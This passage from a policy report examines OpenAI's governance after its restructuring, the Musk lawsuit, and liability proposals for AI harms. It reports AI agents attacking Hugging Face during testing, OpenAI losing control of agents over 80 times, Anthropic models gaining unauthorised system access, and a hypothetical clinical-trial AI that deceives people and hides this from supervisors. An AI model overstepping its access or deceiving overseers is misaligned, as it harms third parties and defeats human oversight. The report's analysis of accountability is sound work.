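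The former directors' testimony in 2026 complicates that finding. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that they criticised Altman's honesty. One of them, Tasha McCauley, said he had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. A lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, told the court that a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra, but he was assuming that the lawyer's facts were true. If they were, Altman's honesty was also a safety issue, because directors cannot oversee a release if executives mislead them about it.

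*5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI's Restructuring* (Lima-Strong, 2025) recounts that in January 2024 Public Citizen asked Attorney General Bonta to investigate whether the nonprofit should be dissolved. Public Citizen read too much into one defeat when it concluded that the for-profit had "won". Employees and Microsoft overturned a sudden, badly explained attempt to replace the chief executive that threatened everyone's job and shares at once. They might well tolerate a request to hold back one model for a few weeks. The 2025 settlement relies heavily on this smaller kind of power.

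### The first year of the settlement

In September 2026 the Not For Private Gain coalition checked whether OpenAI had kept the 20 concessions it made to the attorneys general. It found that OpenAI had kept five. Outsiders had little way to check another eight, which the coalition presumed OpenAI had kept because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the promise to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

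Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the board of the company they supervise. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. On 9 September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, which met the requirement for a second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board.

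Christiano is an outspoken choice for OpenAI's board. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop a now-standard method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also said that developers could make their work safer by slowing down when necessary, and that the world should judge them by behaviour it can verify.

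His appointment gives the Safety and Security Committee someone who can challenge engineers' technical claims. But he has one vote, and every other member except the chair, Zico Kolter, also sits on the PBC's board.

The committee seems to have few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." His description seems inconsistent with the settlement, which lets a committee of the nonprofit overrule the PBC on safety.

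The Foundation is rich enough to do more. Its tax filing valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that is equity in the PBC or rights to more equity, which the Foundation cannot easily spend. But the memorandum already requires the PBC to lend the Foundation staff for free, so the Foundation could ask for a team of engineers now.

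The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed why such a team would matter. OpenAI employees had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation weeks earlier, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

When California sued over the attack in November, it named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The settlement's defenders had hoped that a public official with authority over the charity could learn what was happening inside the company. Bonta brought the case under unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which he could use against any business.

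### Checking the campaigners' report card

A year after the settlement, campaigners who had complained to Bonta in May 2026 about the board's independence published a harsher assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*. They are separate from Not For Private Gain, whose work they cite. They argue that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, so the report card gives one side's view. Much of it holds up, but some of it is overstated.

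They count the boards correctly. They say OpenAI added Christiano "at the last minute", but by their own account he joined about six weeks before the deadline. They suspect OpenAI added him for public relations, because it was being criticized over the Hugging Face attack. They may be right, but he has the same vote whatever OpenAI's motive was.

The campaigners say in their summary that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but in their longer account the closures span about two years. OpenAI closed two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the settlement, so only Mission Alignment and Preparedness could have been dissolved since the restructuring.

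A company can continue a team's work after closing the team. OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. But its head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the attack, so the campaigners are right that OpenAI was losing senior safety staff at a bad time.

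They also say that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The word "safely" did disappear from the mission statement in its tax filings. The OpenAI Foundation now describes its mission as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The deletion probably has little legal effect, because a separate rule in the settlement requires directors to put the mission first on safety decisions.

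The most serious charge is self-dealing, and the facts behind it are well supported. A court filing in Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.

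Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors then serving as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. No court has found that they engaged in self-dealing, which means using their position to enrich themselves. A director can lawfully own part of a supplier if they disclose the interest and leave decisions about that supplier to others. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. The PBC's board also decides which of its directors count as independent. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to examine Altman's dealings.

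OpenAI has responded to criticism of its safety record partly by inviting more outside scrutiny. After the attack, it urged Governor Newsom to strengthen California's SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. In November it announced that four outside groups would work in a secure environment on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessors may well learn more than a committee of part-time directors, but OpenAI chose them, and neither its charter nor the memorandum requires it to keep them.

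### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had turned an organisation he funded as a charity into a business that enriched them. He wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also sought damages, which The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion.

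OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions, that he had supported commercial structures while he was involved with OpenAI, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, and that he could hardly make sense of the accusation that he had stolen a charity.

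On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

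The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place without approving it. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* noted, or whether the new arrangement protects the mission. It also did not assess OpenAI's safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers beforehand that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

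The verdict does not bind the attorneys general either. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a claim over a charity's assets, and Lima-Strong noted that both states could reopen the matter if OpenAI breaks its pledges.

The time limit makes private lawsuits a poor defence against gradual change. OpenAI moved away from its original form in several steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sues after the first step can show little harm, but one who waits to see where the steps lead may run out of time. Musk, who lost his case because of the time limit, complained afterwards that the only question was "WHEN they did it".

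The trial made much evidence public, including Taylor's description of the nonprofit and Altman's holdings. Campbell said Microsoft had begun using a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal safety board reviewed it. She did not think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became so. She also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's.

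In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer said that the Foundation was in charge in name only and had hired its first employees a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury never had to consider that argument, but *Not For Private Gain* later made much the same point about staffing.

### Has either structure delayed a release?

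OpenAI's structure has restrained it at least twice. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused other delays. He said the company had not pushed back. This is the best evidence that a nonprofit committee can restrain a frontier developer.

OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for the delays mentioned in the testimony. The settlement may not have led to them, since OpenAI (2025) said in February of that year, eight months before the settlement, that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. A delay of a few days would be much weaker evidence of restraint than one that made OpenAI lose its lead over a competitor.

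OpenAI's Astra model was a more visible test. In August 2026 the company paused some of Astra's training and evaluation because the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had released Astra by mid-September.

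The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes slow down to its own disadvantage, but it is not known whether the committee asked for it. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It had not done so by the time it designated Astra, so it was devising the safeguards while preparing the release. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after the release the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. In February, OpenAI had disputed a similar accusation about an earlier model.

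The Hugging Face attack also exposed a limit of a power over releases. The models that carried out the attack were still in testing, so a committee that looked only at finished models would have seen them too late. The committee's remit does cover development, but its members would need to know what was happening in the laboratory each week, and they have no known staff to tell them. In May OpenAI also adopted a second, weaker safety framework to comply with SB 53. It applies mostly to models OpenAI deploys externally, while the older framework also covers models it uses internally. Not For Private Gain worries that the company now takes the older framework less seriously, because SB 53's penalties apply to breaches of the newer one.

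Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not known to have stopped or delayed a model, and it has no power to do so directly. Anthropic has said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, but its leaders made that decision before the trust existed.

Anthropic's managers seem to have written better rules for themselves than most of their competitors have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, but only 34%, and was the only company to describe in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer. Across the industry, the paper found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto over major steps such as pausing development. Anthropic's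 models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, in incidents that Not For Private Gain considers less serious than OpenAI's.

### What a stock-market listing changes

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. Days later, news broke that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and efforts to keep users engaged, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously. Attorneys general can investigate any company over how it treats consumers, so the investigation doesn't test the nonprofit's control, though it could matter a great deal to users.

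In August OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, but it had not listed by early December. Selling new shares slightly weakens the Foundation's protection against the removal of directors it supports. Not For Private Gain calculated that the Foundation's 26% stake would have fallen to about 22% if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March had gone into new shares. If votes follow share ownership, other shareholders would then need about 86% of their own votes to remove such a director, down from about 90%.

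A listing should also reveal more about the structure, because OpenAI will have to publish its prospectus before selling shares to the public. American rules require a prospectus to describe significant deals in which directors have a personal interest. These disclosures could settle some of the arguments about Cerebras and Helion. The published terms may also show whether the safety committee keeps its contractual powers after the listing.

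Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its trust had chosen business leaders as directors, including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. There is no public record of the trust's directors outvoting management, and in early October they could not have done so because one of their seats was empty.

The listing is too recent to show whether the trustees will resist pressure over the share price. That pressure could come from employees, many of whom own shares and can now see their value change every day. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's employees might only have to vote with the founders to overrule their board, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to overrule theirs in 2023.

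## Would making developers pay for harm make them more careful?

A board that cares only about profit will still try to prevent harm if the company has to pay for it. Liability therefore appeals to people who doubt that a charter or a trust can hold a company to its mission. It also has support in the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI safe means making its creators "liable for what they build and generate," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules.

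In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), several legal experts say that existing law may be too weak. Few precedents settle how careful a developer must be, or who pays when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does damage.

### What a claimant has to prove

Someone harmed by an AI system can try three main kinds of claim in the United States, mostly under state law.

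The most familiar basis for liability is negligence. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury or loss. With AI, the failure to take reasonable care is usually the hardest part to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the claimant has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, not building the system does not count as such a step. The developer also holds the evidence about its design, training and safety choices, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, says places an impossible burden on victims.

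Under strict liability, people have to pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour has to compensate you however good the cage was. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a large risk even when everyone involved is careful. A court could put the training of unpredictable AI systems in this category, or a legislature could tell it to. Training could count as uncommon even though many people use AI, because the court would be classifying only the training, and few companies train frontier models.

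Product liability falls between the two. A company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, and the claimant has to prove the defect but not carelessness. A manufacturing defect, where one item is made differently from the rest, makes little sense for software because every copy is the same. Claimants therefore argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. In many states they must point to a reasonable alternative design, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence. Developers also argue that product liability law doesn't apply to their models, and courts are unsure whether a model is a product, according to the Future of Life Institute.

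All of these claims also require proof that the developer's system caused the harm, and a model's behaviour depends partly on the person using it. A hospital that gives an agent careless instructions may be more to blame than the company that trained the agent. Developers often use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers, even though a small business can do little to test or repair a frontier model.

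### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A regulator tells a company what to do before anyone is hurt, while under liability the company decides for itself and pays for the harm that results. Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on four things.

- **Who knows the risk.** If the company understands its risks and the cost of reducing them better than a regulator does, it is better to let the company choose its precautions and pay for its mistakes.
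- **Ability to pay.** A judgment-proof company has too little reason to prevent a disaster, so regulation has the advantage.
- **The chance of escaping suit.** Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. This also favours regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts cost nothing until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. This usually favours liability.

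Shavell concluded that society often needs both.

Liability is an awkward fit for frontier AI in nearly every respect. Developers know far more about their models than any public agency does, but even they don't fully understand how the models work. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. Harm from AI is easier to trace than harm from climate change, where nobody can connect a particular flood to a particular power station, but tracing is much harder when the harm is a gradual loss of trust in what people read.

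Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Roughly half of the money paid in American injury cases reaches the victims, according to figures collected in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). The federal vaccine injury scheme, which works without ordinary lawsuits, delivers about 85%.

### Why a company might skip a worthwhile precaution

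An invented example shows how a developer's inability to pay and its chance of avoiding a lawsuit combine. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), ten times its cost, so society would be better off if the developer paid for it.

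The developer, however, can pay only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, and if the disaster happens, there is a 40% chance that a court will hold it liable. The precaution therefore saves the developer an expected 0.5% × 40% × $20 billion, or $40 million. That is less than the precaution's $50 million cost, so the developer skips it.

Neither problem would be enough on its own:

| Most the developer can pay | Chance that a court holds it liable | What the precaution saves it | Does it spend the $50 million? |
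|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 40% | $200 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 100% | $100 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 40% | $40 million | No |

The example assumes that a developer is equally likely to be held liable whether or not it took the precaution. If a court applying negligence law could reliably recognise the precaution and clear any developer that had taken it, the developer would buy it, because spending $50 million would avoid its whole expected bill of $80 million (1% × 40% × $20 billion). Negligence therefore works well when everybody knows what the right precaution is, which is often not the case for frontier models.

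Real frontier developers may be able to pay much more than $20 billion. A company that investors value at $1.4 trillion could in principle cover a $100 billion judgment by selling shares. But its shares would be worth much less after it caused a disaster, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Some harms, such as a pandemic that began with an engineered virus, would be too large for any company to pay for.

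### How to charge for a disaster nobody can pay for

Weil (2024) proposes the fullest answer to these problems in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil argues that the basic failure is that developers create risks that other people bear, and that the natural remedy is to make developers bear them. Other legal scholars had argued that lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil wants liability to play the main role and regulation a supporting one, and proposes three changes to the law to achieve this.

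Strict liability would make a developer more likely to pay for harm. In the example above, raising the chance of liability from 40% to just over 50% would change the developer's decision. Weil also thinks strict liability would encourage research. A developer that only has to be reasonably careful can stop once it has adopted the usual practices, but one that pays for every accident gains from discovering a precaution that nobody uses yet. This matters because nobody knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe.

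Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and more of it as their models became more dangerous. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model, or investors to put up the money instead, could not deploy it. In the example, the developer would buy the precaution if its insurance covered more than $25 billion, provided the insurer noticed and cut the premium. Insurance would help even when executives honestly believe their models are safe, because the insurer would have its own money at stake. Weil admits that the insurance requirement is partly regulation, since it can block a model's deployment before anyone is hurt.

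Some harms are too large to insure. If a model killed most of humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that it has been taking such a risk.

Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, so compensation comes to $10 million. A jury then decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each of the hundred people would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

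The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and American law makes such an award hard to win. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. State courts could change some of these rules themselves, but Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed, and it would also give developers advance warning.

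It's not obvious how a jury would arrive at 0.2%. If it chose 0.02% instead, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and expert witnesses could probably defend either number. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and before any accident has given them evidence. That is fair, but a regulator can be less exact than a jury, which has to name a sum. To require the $50 million precaution, the regulator only has to be confident that it is worth more than it costs.

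*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds that small accidents related to the worst risks might be hard to find, and that a developer would learn little from a punitive award about what to fix. Trout would rather have the government act as insurer and charge developers according to the risk they create. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes nuclear power as a model for disasters that private insurers could still cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy insurance and capped their liability. Weil rejects that model because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil argues that a cap would therefore relieve developers of the risk that should worry them most.

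Weil concedes that the scheme depends on near misses. If developers expect no serious accident before a catastrophe, the threat of punitive damages in smaller cases won't deter them. They could also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Near misses were mostly hypothetical when Weil wrote this in 2024, but the events of July 2026 have made it much easier to believe that some will occur.

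### Ball's objections to governing AI by lawsuit

Dean Ball wrote the main reply to proposals of this kind while at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Ball accepts that developers should bear some of the cost of the harm they make possible, but doubts that juries can assign it well. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they produce few precedents, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day care providers to get insurance. Under Weil's scheme, an AI developer without insurance could not release its model.

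Ball mainly objects to making developers pay when customers misuse AI. If a fraudster uses the telephone to rob thousands of people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. Ball thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology, underlying most of what people do, and that holding developers liable for every misuse would be like charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself." Negligence law normally limits liability to harm a company could foresee. But people can use intelligence for anything, so Ball argues it is hard to say what a developer could not have foreseen.

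An AI developer has more control than a telephone company over how much its product helps a fraudster, because it trains its model to refuse some requests and chooses how much effort to put into that training. The range of foreseeable misuse is also limited in practice. Developers list particular dangers in their safety policies, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and test for them. A court could hold a developer responsible for the dangers it lists without holding it responsible for everything a clever person might do with the model.

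Ball would let private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Several bodies would compete, which Ball thinks would produce better methods than a single agency could. But developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, though their success would depend heavily on how willing the government was to withdraw a lenient body's licence.

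Ball and Weil disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball writes that if an OpenAI model escaped from its secure testing environment and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should face tort liability." Weil's clinical trial example is similar, because the system also does something nobody asked it to do. A statute Ball drafted later would leave the states' ordinary injury law in place. They mainly disagree about whether a developer should be liable when a terrorist uses a working model to build a weapon.

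### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have brought the best-known injury cases against AI companies so far. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including the product liability claim. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

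*Raine v. OpenAI* followed in August 2025. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the GPT-4o model encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing to release it ahead of a competitor. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the conversations continued.

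OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. The same month, seven more claimants sued OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

Claimants in these cases have a transcript, which most victims of AI will not have, so they can point to the message at which a different design would have ended the conversation or brought in a human. They still have to prove causation, which is difficult because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act.

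The companies did become more careful. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025. The lawsuits were one reason, along with a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and terrible publicity. The changes also cost little compared with the value of the products. Still, the companies' response is roughly what Shavell's analysis predicts when a harm is visible, traceable to one company and small enough to pay for.

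The cases have done less to settle the law. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. A month earlier, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which generally sides with companies facing such claims, had pointed out that no court had yet found a developer liable in the chatbot cases. Settlements leave open whether developers are liable, as Ball feared.

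### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's case concerns people who had never used the product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, and the state's Attorney General sued in San Francisco Superior Court in November.

The complaint relies on two California laws. The unfair competition law forbids businesses from acting unlawfully or misleading the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and broke its own policies while assuring people that it tested its models in secure conditions with constant oversight. Public nuisance law covers conditions that endanger the community, such as air pollution from a factory. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate containment or monitoring.

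Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to end the danger. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face. The suit is closer to regulation than to Weil's kind of liability, because its most important result could be a judge's order about how OpenAI must run its tests. The state has a major advantage over a private claimant because it does not have to show that any particular victim lost money.

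Foreseeability is likely to be central. Bonta argues that, behind the "rogue AI" story, OpenAI simply tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It is hard not to agree with Bonta that this is an admission about the company's monitoring.

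In October, before California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

Bonta also uses OpenAI's warnings against it. The company has written about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps to show that it could have foreseen one. The inference is reasonable, but it gives other developers a reason to write less down. Strict liability would weaken that incentive, because a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it had foreseen the accident.

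### Proposals in Congress and the states

The attack also exposed a gap in criminal law. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent hacks a company without being told to. In remarks that Stanciuc quotes, Weil warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

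Three proposals in Congress would make developers easier to punish or sue:

| Proposal | When a developer is liable | Who could act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Injured people, the US attorney general, state attorneys general | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | It failed to take reasonable measures against hacking, and knew or should have known what its agent could do | The US attorney general, state attorneys general | Announced October 2026 |
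| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | People harmed by the agent | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would resolve the dispute over whether AI is a product by defining it as one, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The bill would also make claims easier to prove by letting courts infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from one, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. A claimant could win by showing that a design was "manifestly unreasonable," a phrase the bill does not define.

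Under the bill, a business that deploys someone else's AI system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, the business could ask the court to drop it from the case, as long as the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would counter contracts that shift liability to customers. The American Association for Justice supports the bill, but it represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in it. Senator Peter Welch, a Democrat, became a cosponsor in March 2026.

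The AI LEAD Act was written with chatbots and children in mind, while Hawley's second bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, responds to rogue agents. It would amend the hacking statute so that developers and the people who operate agents could face civil and criminal liability. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be held to a "should have known" standard, so a company could not protect itself by declining to test how well its models hack. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, a threat that would still deter them if their company could never pay the damages.

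Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes furthest towards strict liability. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A week earlier, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made a narrower proposal to a Senate subcommittee. He recommended strict liability where an AI-related cyberattack causes serious injury or death, and a right for victims to sue under the hacking statute (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

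In the worked example, all of these proposals would mainly raise the 40% chance that a developer has to pay. That may be enough for a harm of ordinary size. The proposals do much less about a disaster that costs more than the developer owns, and Weil's insurance requirement would help most in that case.

Hawley's bills face opposition from his own party. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, and the administration wants to rely on existing law, although it praises liability. But another Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn, has drafted a federal duty of care.

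Some state proposals would have reduced developers' liability. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill. Private bodies would have certified developers, who would then have had a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would give developers much more protection in return for fewer obligations. It would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. To qualify, they would only have to publish safety reports and not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in spring 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. The shield would change little for the very largest disasters, because no developer could pay for them anyway.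 It would matter most for harms of perhaps $1 billion to $100 billion, which a developer would fear but could still pay for.

### The European Union's two directives

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the negligence standard but made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken certain duties, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

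The revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still working out whether software is one. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A court may also presume a defect if the company refuses to obey an order to disclose relevant evidence.

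A European family in the Raines' position would therefore start with a much better case. The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. But it compensates only individuals, not companies, and does not cover property used only for work, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its own losses from OpenAI.

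## Would rights over training data limit what developers can build?

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. Rights over data could take effect much earlier, because a developer has to gather its training material before it has a model that could hurt anyone. If the people who made that material or appear in it could refuse its use, they would have some say over what developers build. So far they have rarely had the chance to refuse. Most American cases concern copying done years earlier, and the largest ended in a payment.

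### Three claims over the same photograph

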